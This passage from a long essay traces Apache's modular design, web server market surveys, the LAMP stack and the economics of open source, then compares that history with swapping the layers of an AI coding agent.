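6. **Fixups.** Modules can make last adjustments here. Thau at first had no use for this phase and included it for future extensions.
7. **Response.** The server sends the page. Had the address belonged to a program, mod_cgi would have run it.
8. **Logging.** The server records the request, and any number of logging modules can each write their own record.

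In each phase the core calls the modules in turn. A module can handle the request, decline it, or return an error code that stops normal processing. If it declines, the server carries on as if the module were not there. In most phases the first module to handle the request ends the phase. A magazine that kept its subscribers in a database could write one module for the identity phase and leave the other seven phases alone. According to Apache Week, somebody had written such a module for the Postgres95 database by spring 1996.

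Thau built nearly all of Apache's standard features as modules too, using the same interface he offered outsiders. This kept the core small and tested whether the interface was good enough for real work. It also let people replace standard features as well as extend them. For instance, Apache's directory listing shows an icon for each file's type. If a site had replaced the module that decides file types, the listing needed to follow the new rules. Thau solved this with the sub-request, in which the listing module has the server process an imaginary request for each file, stopping just before it would send anything, and then reads the file's type from the result.

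Thau also made it harder for a careless contributor to break the server. The old NCSA server started a new process for each request, and the operating system cleaned up when the process ended. A faster server keeps its processes running through hundreds of requests, so memory builds up if a module fails to release it. He tied the memory and open files used for each request to a common pool, which the server emptied when the request ended.

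An Apache module could not add a new protocol. This limit mattered commercially because Netscape charged $5,000 for encryption. To make Apache work with SSL, Netscape's encryption protocol, a programmer named Ben Laurie had to rewrite functions in the core, which was possible because he could change the source code.

### Netscape and Microsoft had extension interfaces too

O'Reilly's third claim, that Apache won because of its modular design and clean extension interface, is much weaker because competitors offered something similar. Thau wrote that Netscape's server interface, NSAPI, came before Apache's and also divided each request into phases. According to the notes in Debian's copy, Apache's division is "more or less the same" as Netscape's, with a few extra stages.

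Microsoft's interface, ISAPI, let programmers set the order in which extensions ran, a feature Thau thought Apache might copy. It could also release memory automatically after each request. Netscape's second version had memory pools and a Java interface, which helped programmers avoid some of the notorious mistakes that C allows. Software companies treated the three interfaces as alternatives. Brown (1996), of the server company Open Market, told a workshop in Paris that modules for FastCGI, a faster replacement for CGI, could plug into all of them.

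Apache had an advantage in letting many people configure one server. Thau argued in *API support for Delegating Control over Server Configuration* that many server interfaces handled this badly. In Apache, a user could put a small settings file named .htaccess in a folder to change how modules treated that folder, including modules from outside the project. The user needed no access to the central settings, and the administrator could limit what the file could change. Microsoft's server relied on Windows file permissions, which worked well for deciding who could read a page but did not extend to other settings. Apache's flexibility required extra work, because the server had to look for .htaccess files on every request even though most folders had none. That was often worthwhile for universities and internet providers, whose users did not necessarily trust one another.

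Apache's modules and core came with their source code, so users who ran into a limit could remove it themselves instead of waiting for the vendor, as users of Netscape's NSAPI or Microsoft's ISAPI had to. Apache also had a clean extension interface, but that can't be what set it apart, because NSAPI and ISAPI were extension interfaces too.

### Fifteen people and three thousand bug reports

The best numbers on who built Apache come from *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development*, a 2000 conference paper by Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb. Fielding was one of Apache's founders. They counted each person's contributions using the project's email archives, which included automatic messages about every code change since February 1996.

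The researchers found 388 people who had contributed code, but the fifteen most active wrote 88 percent of the added lines. Repairs were more widely shared. 182 people contributed to 695 changes that fixed reported problems, and the top fifteen made 66 percent of those changes. About 3,060 people sent in 3,975 problem reports, and most of them sent only one. Apache was therefore the work of a small team with a very large group of testers, contrary to the popular picture of a crowd writing a program together. Its code was more concentrated among the top fifteen programmers than in the two commercial projects for which the researchers give the same breakdown, where the figures were 68 percent and 33 percent.

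Apache relied on users as testers, so more defects remained after release. It had 2.64 post-release defects per thousand added lines, against 0.1 to 0.7 in four commercial telecommunications products. The companies behind those products ran a formal testing stage before release, which Apache lacked. The three products with figures from that stage onward had 5.7 to 6.9 defects per thousand added lines, so Apache's code seems to have had fewer defects before systematic testing. Mockus and colleagues call these comparisons suggestive, since the commercial products were very different from Apache and probably less heavily used. Apache settled half of its problem reports within a day, though a tenth took more than 140 days.

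The group made decisions by email vote. Under the rules in *About Apache*, a code change during a release cycle needed three votes in favour and no veto, and a veto needed a convincing technical reason. The group admitted new members after about six months of steady work. It grew from eight members at the start to 25 by the time of the study.

The extension interface mattered most for programmers outside this group. They could write modules without needing a vote, and the fifteen core developers did not have to read their code. Mockus and colleagues counted well over a hundred modules that third parties distributed themselves, many of which contained more code than the core server. The figures above exclude these modules.

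### Why did webmasters choose it?

Four servers matter here, and they differ in ways that help to separate the explanations.

| Server | Price in the mid-1990s | Source open to change | Ways to extend it | Ran on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Free | Yes | Modules, CGI | Unix; later also Windows NT |
| NCSA httpd 1.3 | Free | Yes | CGI | Unix |
| Netscape | $1,495 and up | No | NSAPI, CGI | Unix and Windows NT |
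| Microsoft IIS | Free with Windows NT Server | No | ISAPI, CGI | Windows NT |

Apache and Netscape's server both ran on Unix and had an extension interface, so modular design is a poor explanation for why Apache did better. They differed in price and in access to the source, and price is a good explanation for small sites. Netcraft, a British internet company that has counted web servers since August 1995, found that the popularity of free servers was one of the few constants in its first year of counting. People had moved from the free servers of NCSA and CERN to those of Apache and Microsoft.

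The operating system probably explains much of why Apache did better than Microsoft's server. Price can't explain it, at least on machines that already had Windows NT Server. In mid-1996 Netcraft put Windows NT at around 18 percent of sites, and Apache's version for NT was still in testing at the start of 1998, so for their first two years the two products mostly ran on different machines. MacManus concludes that they were not true competitors. But according to a list of press coverage that Apache kept, Bill Gates told CNET in August 1996 that Apache was Microsoft's biggest server competitor and was "gaining share faster than Netscape".

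The comparison with NCSA's server is the strongest evidence that modular design helped Apache win. Both servers were free and came with source code, and sites could switch from NCSA's to Apache with few changes to their settings. Thau called the NCSA program "thoroughly monolithic", meaning that its functions were tangled together. But the program had also lost its author and about a year of development, and Hartill found a serious fault in its next version during testing. Netcraft's figures can't show how a patched but unmodular Apache would have done, because the first count came in August 1995, a month after the group had adopted Thau's design.

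Apache's early share came from NCSA. NCSA had 57 percent of sites in August 1995. The following April, Apache had 29 percent and NCSA 26, so commercial servers had barely reduced the combined share. Few sites needed to switch, because the web was growing so fast that the number running NCSA's server rose nearly sixfold in the survey's first year even as its share fell sharply. New webmasters were choosing Apache where a year earlier they would have chosen NCSA. Compatibility with the NCSA server must have helped, though it gets little attention in accounts that start with modularity.

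Hosting companies, which kept many customers' sites on the same computer, were another large group of Apache users. Mike Prettejohn, Netcraft's director, said in the Apache Group's *Apache Webserver Serves Over Half the Internet* (1998) that stability and support for virtual domains had made Apache the standard choice for these companies. A virtual domain is one of several web addresses that a single server answers for, each with its own pages. Apache's first public announcement, in April 1995, listed this feature. Price probably didn't decide the matter for hosting companies, since a $1,495 licence comes to about $1.50 a site on a computer that holds a thousand. The .htaccess files would have mattered more, because they let customers change their own settings without phoning the hosting company.

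In 1999 O'Reilly attributed Apache's success to its commitment to open standards, and some evidence also supports this explanation. *About Apache* lists preventing any company's "ownership" of the web's protocols as a reason for giving the software away, and Apache was among the first servers to support HTTP 1.1. But a commitment to open standards better explains why developers worked on Apache than why a webmaster would install it.

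Modular design had its clearest effect in the summer of 1995, when it brought the developers back. After that, outside modules made Apache more useful, but so did the open source code, the hosting features and the price, and all of these arrived together. O'Reilly is right that modularity was necessary, or nearly so, but he has not shown that it was enough, and the record of Netscape's server suggests it wasn't.

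### What the surveys counted

Netcraft's survey sends a request to every website name it can find, and the reply normally names the server software. The Apache Group (1996) announced on 3 April 1996 that Apache had become the most widely used server in this survey, with 29 percent of just over 150,000 servers. Netcraft's *December 1996 Web Server Survey* (1996) put Apache's share at 41 percent. It passed half in January 1998, with 50.24 percent of 1.83 million sites, and reached 63 percent in June 2001, according to The Register's *Netcraft posts June 2001 Web survey* (2001). Microsoft then had 20 percent and Netscape's main server had 6 percent. Apache was still gaining in 2004, when InternetNews' *May 2004 Netcraft Survey Highlights* (2004) put its share at 67 percent.

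Apache's lead looked much smaller when counted in other ways. *Microsoft Increases Share of Web Server Market* (Afzali, 1998) reports a November 1998 survey of 53,000 web operators in the United States by the research firm SiteMetrics. Apache had 36 percent, Microsoft almost 28 and Netscape 19. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, Netscape was still first with 33 percent, although its share had fallen quickly from 47 percent in February.

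Microsoft did best among sites that handled payments and other private data. ServerWatch's *The January 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey is out* (2001) gives Apache 59 percent of all sites and Microsoft 21 percent. In Netcraft's separate survey of sites performing encrypted transactions, Microsoft had 49 percent and was gaining every month. Netcraft thought this was because Unix had no straightforward alternative to Microsoft's software for running an online shop.

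Netcraft also tried to count computers by sending nearly simultaneous requests to different addresses and looking for small similarities in the replies that revealed a shared machine. The Register reported that in March 2001, 49.2 percent of the computers running public websites used Windows and 28.5 percent used Linux. Webster (2001), in *Netcraft Web Server Survey Results for September Out*, gives Windows 49.6 percent six months later. Because these figures cover operating systems, they are only a rough guide to the use of Microsoft's server. Apache and Netscape's software could also run on Windows by then.

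A small example shows how all these numbers can be right at once. Suppose a hosting company keeps 95 sites on one computer that runs Apache. Sixty of them are parked, meaning that somebody has registered the address but put up only a placeholder page. Three of the others take card payments. Five larger businesses each run one site on their own Windows computer with Microsoft's server, and three of those sites take card payments.

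| What is counted | Apache | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 95 of 100 (95%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Sites in real use | 35 of 40 (88%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Sites that take card payments | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Computers | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The real web of 2001 was less extreme, but Netcraft explained its results the same way. Hosting companies used Apache and packed as many sites as they could onto each machine to save money, while Windows was most popular with businesses that hosted their own sites. The last row is the relevant one for someone selling server software, while the first two are more useful to someone designing a browser because they show what a visitor is likely to encounter.

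### Microsoft's late lead, and who leads now

Suppose the hosting company in the example moves its 60 parked addresses to a Windows machine. Microsoft's share of all sites rises from 5 percent to 65 percent, although no one has built a new website or changed which sites they visit. Something very similar happened in the 2010s.

By then Netcraft was also publishing a count of active sites, which leaves out sites that software generates automatically. Netcraft's *July 2007 Web Server Survey* (2007) shows Microsoft competing seriously on this measure, with 36 percent to Apache's 50. Microsoft's share of active sites then fell while its share of all sites rose, passing Apache's in July 2014. Microsoft's *IIS is now the market leader with a 37.5% share* (2014) presents this as a victory but notes that Apache still led on some other measures. Netcraft's *July 2014 Web Server Survey* (2014) gives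 Microsoft less than 12 percent of active sites and a similar share of the million busiest.

| Date | Apache, all sites | Microsoft, all sites | Apache, active sites | Microsoft, active sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 63% | 20% | 62% | 26% |
| July 2014 | below 37.5% | 37.5% | 51% | 12% |
| July 2017 | about 18% | 53% | 45% | 7% |
| July 2026 | 11.5% | below 8.1% | 12% | below 10.4% |

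Microsoft's web server software first passed half of all site names in July 2017, when Netcraft found it on 53.2 percent. But the *July 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017) noted that Apache had led in active sites in every count since that measure began in 2000, although Microsoft had come within ten points a few times in the 2000s. The *June 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017) classed only 1.5 percent of Microsoft's 862 million sites as active. Microsoft's lead in site names was also fragile. The *November 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017) reported that Microsoft lost 228 million sites in a single month, more than 190 million of them at one hosting provider.

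Netcraft responded by adding a count of unique domains in the *December 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017). It expected this count to be steadier because one domain can have any number of site names under it. But a large host could still change the count substantially. In 2020 the domain seller GoDaddy moved its customers' parked domains to different software. The *September 2020 Web Server Survey* (2020) reported that the change affected about 15 million domains, and Microsoft's share of domains fell by six points.

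Nginx, another open-source server, displaced Apache. Apache had run more than a third of all sites from June 1996 until February 2016, according to the *July 2019 Web Server Survey* (2019). By July 2019, nginx had also passed a third and led Apache by almost seven percentage points.

Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) ranks nginx first among all sites with 20.4 percent, followed by Cloudflare with 16.7, Apache with 11.5 and OpenResty, which is built on nginx, with 8.0. Cloudflare leads among active sites with 23.5 percent and among the million busiest with 28.3. Nginx runs on 43.9 percent of computers, Apache on 18.8 and Microsoft on 5.7. Single hosts seem to move these totals as much as ever. OpenResty lost 42.9 million sites in Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) and gained 39.5 million in July.

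Cloudflare is a different kind of competitor, a commercial company whose network receives visitors' requests for its customers' sites, answers those it can, and passes the rest to the customers' own servers. Netcraft can identify only the machine that receives the request, a limitation it described in 2001, so a site that it credits to Cloudflare may well run Apache or nginx on its own servers. Open-source programs still dominate the count of computers, but Cloudflare now answers requests for more of the busiest sites than any single server program does.

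### Did neither company win?

Netscape's servers peaked at 17 percent of sites in March 1996, and even the large corporations that had preferred them were leaving within three years.

Whether Microsoft lost depends on what winning means, but O'Reilly was wrong on any measure to call its server "history". Five years after Apache 1.0, Microsoft's server ran about half of the sites that handled encrypted transactions, and Windows ran about half of the web's computers. Microsoft gave the server away to sell Windows, so this was a good and probably profitable result.

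In 2001 Internet Explorer had nearly the whole browser market, but more than three-fifths of the sites its users visited ran on Apache. A version of Internet Explorer that worked properly only with Microsoft's server would have failed on most of the web, so dominance in browsers did not give Microsoft control of the web's protocols.

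## What did the LAMP stack change, and who profited from it?

Apache could serve web pages, but a site needed other software to generate them. A magazine with a thousand articles could edit a thousand HTML files by hand, or it could store the articles in a database and have a program assemble each page when a reader requested it. In the second half of the 1990s, free software became good enough to run the database, assemble the pages and serve them, so a small site could publish from a database without buying software from Microsoft, Netscape or Oracle.

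### How four programs make one page

Linux is an operating system, which divides a computer's memory and processor time among programs, stores their files and manages the network connection. Linus Torvalds released its core in 1991, while he was a student in Helsinki. MySQL is a database that keeps information in tables and answers queries written in SQL, a standard language. A Swedish company began developing it in the mid-1990s. PHP is a programming language whose commands can be written inside an HTML page. Some sites used Perl or Python instead.

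Suppose a reader follows a link to /article.php?id=42.

1. Linux receives the request from the network and passes it to Apache.
2. Apache sees the ending ".php" and hands the request to PHP, which usually ran inside the server as an Apache module.
3. The PHP script takes the number 42 from the address and sends MySQL a query: `SELECT title, body FROM articles WHERE id = 42`.
4. MySQL finds the matching row and returns the title and the text.
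5. The script puts both into an HTML template, along with the menu and the date.
6. Apache sends the result, which looks to the browser like any page stored in a file.

One short script and one database table can produce any number of pages. Visitors can add rows to the table by posting a comment or placing an order, which makes the site an application as much as a publication. O'Reilly (1999), in *Hardware, Software, and Infoware*, described friends who wanted to buy their first computer just to shop at Amazon. A website had become a reason to own a PC, as spreadsheets had been earlier.

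Michael Kunze coined the name LAMP in a 1998 article for *c't*, a German computer magazine, arguing that a bundle of free software could compete with expensive commercial packages. The article must have appeared around June, though people usually date it to December because its web address contains "98/12". The 12 is an issue number. The magazine came out every two weeks, and Linux Today's *Linux and NT as web server on the test bed* links to a 1999 *c't* article numbered 99/13, which can't refer to a month. A Guardian article excerpted in *Lamp Lights Up the World* (Webster, 2003) traces the name's spread through German user groups and into job descriptions. The letters never had strict meanings. In *L.A.M.P*, a talk to a German computer club, Schmiedehausen (2000) used Linux to stand for free operating systems in general and observed that LAMP sounds better than FAMP or NAMP.

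### What a small site saved

Microsoft sold the closest commercial equivalent. The table compares its list prices from around 2001 with what the free components cost.

| Job | Microsoft | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows 2000 Server, $999 | Linux, free |
| Web server | Internet Information Server, included | Apache, free |
| Database | SQL Server 2000 Standard, $4,999 per processor | MySQL, free or $495 |
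| Page language | Active Server Pages, included | PHP, free |
| Total for a one-processor machine | about $6,000 | $0 to $495 |

A commercial MySQL licence cost $495, and DQ India's *Software shift* says 5,000 customers had bought one. Most users took the free version. Linux Today's *Why and How I Installed PHP4, MySQL, and Apache on Windows 98* notes that businesses were at first expected to pay a nominal fee for MySQL, while the other three components were free. Users who didn't want to install four programs separately could buy a kit. Linux Today's *Nusphere MySQL ignites LAMP* describes one for $79, or $299 a year with support and updates.

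Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, pointed out in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that software with a free licence still costs money, because it takes time to set up a system and retrain people. A consultant's fee for a week or two could easily exceed the $6,000 licence bill. On a hosting company's shared machine, each customer's share of that bill would have been a few dollars.

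The saving grew with the number of machines. *Software shift* reports that Corporate Express, an office-supplies distributor in Colorado, said open-source programs had saved it up to $6.1 million over three years. Amazon reported in 2001 that its quarterly technology costs had fallen by $17 million, or about 25%, and gave its move to Linux as a main reason. Small teams inside large companies probably benefited more from not needing approval for a purchase than from the saving itself. The Guardian article describes their sites as going up "under the business radar". Microsoft responded in April 2003 with a cut-price edition of Windows for web servers, at about $400.

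### Which parts did sites replace?

O'Reilly's fifth claim is that a market stays open if people can easily swap one component for another, and the LAMP stack is his best example. In 2000, Schmiedehausen's slides already listed substitutes, including Oracle as a database and "any other programming language" in place of PHP. Sites could also combine open-source and proprietary software. According to Linux Journal's *How Linux Makes Companies Smarter*, the travel agency Orbitz ran Apache on Linux for its web servers but used proprietary software behind them to run the application. It had more than 750 Linux machines.

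Wikipedia moved its database from MySQL to MariaDB in 2013, and readers noticed nothing. MariaDB is a version of MySQL that MySQL's original author started in 2009, shortly before Oracle acquired MySQL. Facebook kept its PHP code but wrote its own software to run it, which roughly halved the load on its processors. Many sites switched from Apache to nginx.

Some of these replacements were easier than others. MariaDB accepts the same commands as MySQL because it began as a copy. Moving to PostgreSQL, another free database, means checking every query, since each database has its own dialect of SQL. Replacing PHP with Python means rewriting the site. Perl fell by the wayside but PHP did not, though O'Reilly's 2026 essay says both did. In 2025 PHP still ran more than 70 percent of the sites whose programming language the survey company W3Techs could identify, largely because WordPress is written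 in it. Programmers often choose another language for new projects, but many existing sites stay on PHP because moving costs too much.

### Why would a company pay for free software?

Companies with shareholders spent large sums on these programs. Spolsky explains the spending through complements, which are products used together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so a company gains if its product's complements become commodities, which many sellers offer in versions so alike that they compete only on price. IBM published the specifications of its PC so that other firms would make cheap add-ons for it. Microsoft kept the right to license its operating system to others, which let a hundred firms make cheap copies of the PC, and the profit went to Microsoft.

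Suppose a business will pay up to $10,000 for a working online shop. It needs a computer, which many firms sell for about $3,000, server software at $4,000, and a consultant to put everything together. The consultant can charge at most $3,000. If the software becomes free, that limit rises to $7,000. Whether consultants get the extra $4,000 depends on how many of them there are. The only good consultant in town could raise the fee, but competition among fifty would leave the savings with the business.

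Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, generalized the idea in a March 2004 talk at a San Francisco conference for open-source businesses. Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces the talk. According to notes taken there and published as *OSBC2004* (2004), he said attractive profits usually come from the stage of production where someone combines components in a non-standard way. When a product becomes modular, so that anyone can assemble it from standard parts, assembly stops paying well and the parts makers earn the money. This is why PC makers had thin margins while Intel and Microsoft prospered.

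O'Reilly applied the same reasoning to open source in an essay called "Open Source Paradigm Shift", which his own list of writings, *Open Source Software*, dates to June 2004 and traces to a talk in May 2003. The Japanese writer umedamochio (2004), in *Open Source Paradigm Shift(Tim O'Reilly)精読1*, quotes its premise that open-source developers were in the position of IBM in 1981, which had changed the rules of its industry and let others collect the rewards. O'Reilly used to ask audiences how many of them used Linux, and some raised their hands. When he asked how many used Google, which ran on Linux, everyone did. He expected the new fortunes to come from services like Google, built on the free stack. Isegoria's *Open Source Paradigm Shift* (2005) repeats a remark by Bob Young, the founder of the Linux company Red Hat, that he wanted to shrink the operating system market, of which Red Hat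 hoped to own a large part.

IBM is the clearest example. In June 1998 it announced that it would support Apache for customers and ship it with WebSphere, its software for running business applications on the web. Hardly anyone used IBM's own web server, so it gave up little. A year later, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Laws of Tech*, the programmer Eric Raymond explained that no single seller of web servers could match Microsoft's money, but a company that contributed to Apache could offer customers the market leader at a fraction of the cost and charge for the software on top. Spolsky added that IBM was turning into a consulting firm, and cheap software leaves customers with more to spend on consultants.

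Sun Microsystems did the same thing and failed. Sun sold computers, but Spolsky noticed in 2002 that it was promoting both free software, which makes software cheap, and Java, which makes one computer as good as another. He asked how Sun would make money once both were commodities. Sun bought MySQL for $1 billion in 2008 and sold itself to Oracle two years later.

### How much did Google save?

*Web Search for a Planet* (2003), by Google engineers Luiz Barroso, Jeffrey Dean and Urs Hölzle, reports that the company used more than 15,000 ordinary PCs. O'Reilly's figure a year later was 100,000, probably an outside estimate. A rack of 88 such PCs, with 176 processors, cost about $278,000, while a single high-end server with eight processors cost about $758,000. PCs break often, so Google wrote software that kept working when they did.

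Free licences were a small part of this. At $400 each, the cheapest edition of Windows would have cost Google $40 million for 100,000 machines, against revenue of $3.2 billion in 2004. It probably mattered more that Google could alter the operating system and that Microsoft, which was building a rival search engine, could not change the terms. O'Reilly makes this argument in 2026, saying that open source let Google and Amazon grow up outside Microsoft's control. He recalls Young telling him, "What we really sell to our customers is control."

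Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist whose firm invested in both Red Hat and MySQL, concludes more broadly in P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy* (2026) that the operator of a technology wins, rather than the owner of its intellectual property. He writes that in 2000 most people would have expected IBM, HP or Intel to lead cloud computing because they owned the technology. Amazon leads it instead because the components were free and no supplier could dictate terms to it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, earned about $12.5 billion in operating income in the last quarter of 2025, about twelve times what Sun paid for MySQL.

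Microsoft is an awkward exception, because it owns Windows and also has the second-largest cloud business. Red Hat sold support for software it gave away, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Because the software was free, data centres became the scarce resource. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could afford to build them around the world, which very few other companies could do.

### What was Apache worth?

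Official statistics value software at what people pay for it, so they count Apache as almost nothing. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2014), the economists Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle estimated Apache's value from what commercial software for the same job would have cost. They used a 1 percent sample of publicly accessible web servers in the United States to estimate how many servers ran Apache, and put the total value at $2 billion to $12 billion. That is between 1.3 and 8.7 percent of the country's stock of packaged software, as measured in the national accounts.

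The range is wide because nobody sells Apache, so it has no obvious price. Valuing it at the price of a substitute also assumes that its users would have paid that price, and a student with a home page would not have. On the other hand, the sample misses servers on companies' internal networks, and the method leaves out whatever people built only because the server was free.

Later work used larger samples. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, followed more than 200,000 medium and large American organizations from 2001 to 2018 and found over $4.5 billion of server software that the statistics had mismeasured. *The State of Open Source Server Software*, by Ackermann and Greenstein (2018), counted web servers worldwide and put the unmeasured value of the open-source ones in the tens of billions of dollars. Even the higher figures are modest compared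 with the value of the trillion-dollar companies that run on such software, but they measure only what users avoided paying. A company's market value also includes everything it built on top of the software.

### Closed services and angry database makers

Linux is licensed under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to provide the source code. Running a changed version on a company's own computers does not count as distribution, so Google could change Linux and keep the changes to itself. Facebook could likewise build on PHP and MySQL without publishing its site's code. Both companies published a good deal of code, but they did not have to, and their users could not inspect the services or run copies of them.

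The same gap hurt companies that made open-source databases. They usually gave away the program and sold support, extra features or a hosted version. A cloud company could sell its own hosted version of the same program to its existing customers. Three database makers changed their licences in response.

| Database | Earlier licence | Change | How cloud companies responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Affero GPL | SSPL, October 2018 | Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepts MongoDB's commands |
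| Elasticsearch | Apache License | SSPL or Elastic's own licence, 2021 | Amazon continued the last open version as OpenSearch |
| Redis | BSD | SSPL or Redis's own licence, March 2024 | Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, a copy of the last open version |

MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which obliges anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for running that service, including backup and monitoring tools. Cloud companies would not do that, and the Open Source Initiative does not accept the SSPL as an open-source licence. Elastic added back a recognised open-source licence in 2024 and Redis did so in 2025, but by then OpenSearch and Valkey had their own developers and customers.

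Amazon wrote DocumentDB to respond to the same commands as MongoDB, so customers could switch to it with few changes to their programs. MongoDB's new licence could not prevent this. Ease of swapping did matter more than the licence, as O'Reilly says, but the company that benefited was the largest in the market.

MongoDB still did well after the change. Its annual revenue rose from under $300 million at the time to about $2 billion six years later, and most of that came from its own cloud service. This supports Gurley's view that the operator wins, because MongoDB prospered by becoming an operator itself.

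### Firefox, Chromium and the cost of a copy

Spolsky saw Netscape's release of its browser code as a defensive move to stop Microsoft from gaining a monopoly over even free browsers. Raymond had already called the release a success in 1999, arguing that it kept Microsoft from locking up the web's standards, but his claim was about five years premature. Once Internet Explorer had won, Microsoft released no major new version of it between 2001 and 2006. Firefox, which grew out of the Netscape code, appeared in November 2004 and had about 32 percent of browser use by the end of 2009, according to the measurement firm StatCounter.

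Most of the money for Firefox came from Google, which paid to be its default search engine. In 2008 Google released its own browser, Chrome, and published most of the code as an open-source project called Chromium. Anyone may copy it, including competitors. Opera moved to Chromium in 2013, and Microsoft gave up on its own engine and rebuilt its Edge browser on Chromium in 2020. Chrome now has about two-thirds of the market.

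Google decides Chromium's direction because it does nearly all the work. By its own count, it made about 94 percent of the code changes in 2024. In 2021 it stopped other Chromium browsers from using the Google service that synchronises bookmarks and passwords. In 2024 and 2025 it removed Chrome's older extension system, which the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin depended on. Google gave security and privacy as the reasons, but critics pointed out that it earns most of its revenue from advertising.

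Any other browser maker may keep the old system, but it must then maintain the removed code itself and fit it into each new version that Google publishes. Spolsky made the general point in 2002, after a Linux developer argued that rewriting hundreds of hardware drivers would cost nothing because volunteers would do it. Spolsky replied that volunteers have limited hours, and that the time spent on drivers would be taken from other work.

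Chromium has an open licence and an extension interface, two of the things that O'Reilly admires in Apache. But Google can still narrow that interface, whereas in the Apache Group a single member with a convincing technical reason could veto a change. Gurley describes similar control over Android, Google's open-source system for phones. Manufacturers may use the code freely, but they get Google's app store, Maps and YouTube only with a version that Google approves. Google instead gave Kubernetes, its software for managing programs across many machines, to a foundation, and it became a standard that Amazon also supports. Gurley attributes much of the difference to the neutral foundation, though Google also had less reason to keep control of Kubernetes, which it released to weaken Amazon.

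### Did the fight over browsers miss search?

In the post that Battelle quotes, Fred Wilson says the companies fighting over browsers missed that "the most important piece of software was the search engine". This fits Christensen's account fairly well, because browsers had become free and similar, and the profit appeared in the next layer up.

Google's revenue growth also supports Wilson's view. Microsoft had almost the entire browser market in 2002 and could send people to its own search page by default, yet Google's revenue grew from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Internet Explorer displayed Google's site as readily as any other because both followed the web's public standards. Site owners also helped Google unintentionally. Battelle points out that nearly all of them let Google copy and index their pages without asking permission.

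Netscape already knew in 1996 that search was worth something, so "missed" is too strong. It chose to rent out places on its search page, charging five search companies $5 million a year each. Gwern mentions another common explanation for Google's rise, that the antitrust case had made Microsoft reluctant to use its old methods against a new rival. Defending Windows had also been a sensible use of Microsoft's money, since in 2004 its revenue was still more than eleven times Google's and came mostly from Windows and Office.

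Browsers still mattered. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, much as it pays Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Gurley thinks Google developed Android mainly because it feared that Apple would come to control most phones and could then charge Google whatever it liked. A company that controls a browser or a phone platform can therefore claim part of what the search engine earns. Wilson's argument is a good warning that the most valuable product may not be among those in the headlines, but neither his argument nor the history of the 1990s provides a way to identify that product in advance.

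### Developers or users?

In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) argues that open source failed at its original political purpose. The free software movement, which Richard Stallman began in 1983, aimed to free computer users, but Kelkar says it freed developers instead. He quotes the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, who wrote "There is no free software" in 2013.

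Kelkar's history suggests why. In the first decades of computing, users were mostly laboratories and large organizations that wrote or altered their own programs, and manufacturers often supplied the source code. AT&T licensed Unix to universities for $150 to $800 with no royalties, and the universities' programmers changed it to suit their needs. The right to change a program was useful because the user was usually a programmer. Twenty years later, most people who used Linux did so by typing a question into Google, and the right to change the software they were using belonged to Google. Kelkar says that the world changed while the practice of sharing code continued, and he doesn't regard this as a betrayal.

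The database disputes and Chromium fit his argument, since companies and their engineers fought over both and ordinary users were not involved. Young's remark about selling control also fits, because Red Hat's customers were businesses. But Firefox gave people who had never programmed a better browser when Microsoft had stopped improving its own. Users also kept some freedom wherever they had their own copy of the software and their data. A shop owner with a WordPress site can have its files and database moved to another hosting company in an afternoon. The same owner can download posts and photographs from Facebook but can't put them back into use elsewhere, because no other company runs Facebook's software.

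## Which parts of an AI product can be swapped, as the parts of the web stack could?

When Wikipedia replaced MySQL with MariaDB, the new database accepted the old queries and returned the same rows. Replacing part of an AI product is less predictable, and how much breaks depends on the part. Coding agents are a good test case because they use every layer of an AI product, and researchers spent much of 2026 swapping the agents' parts and measuring the results.

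### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose some customers of an online shop pay for shipping twice. A programmer opens a coding agent and describes the problem in a sentence.

1. The harness assembles a request from its own standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the project's notes and the programmer's sentence.
2. It sends the request to the company that runs the model, where inference software runs the model on specialised chips.
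3. The model's reply asks for a tool, perhaps a search of the shop's code for the word "shipping".
4. The harness runs the search on the programmer's computer, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, sometimes more than a hundred times. The model asks for the customer's complaint from a ticketing system, then for a change to a file, then for a run of the shop's tests.
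6. When the tests pass, the model writes a summary, and the programmer decides whether to accept the change.

| Layer | In the example | Nearest web counterpart | Who can replace it, and what breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's or Google's processors | Intel processors in servers | Whoever runs the model, after adapting the inference software |
| Cloud | Amazon's or Google's data centres | Hosting company | The customer, if another cloud offers the same model |
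| Inference software | vLLM, or a lab's own program | Web server | Whoever runs the model; customers notice little |
| Model | Claude, GPT or Kimi | None | The customer; results change and instructions may need new tuning |
| Programming interface | OpenAI's request format | SQL | The customer; features special to one provider stop working |
| Harness | Claude Code, OpenCode or Pi | Apache and its modules | The programmer, in minutes; the cost per task can change severalfold |
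| Tool protocol | MCP | HTTP | Nobody alone, since both ends must change |
| Context and memory | Code, tickets, the agent's notes | MySQL database | The customer, for files it holds; memory in a vendor's account may stay behind |
| Application | The coding product as a whole | Website | The customer, who loses whatever only that product stored |

The harness calls on outside tools as Apache calls on modules, but unlike Apache it runs on the user's side, as the browser does. Someone who rents a proprietary model has little control over the chips, cloud or inference software, just as a visitor to a website can't choose its server. A company that runs an open-weight model itself chooses all three and has to pay for them.

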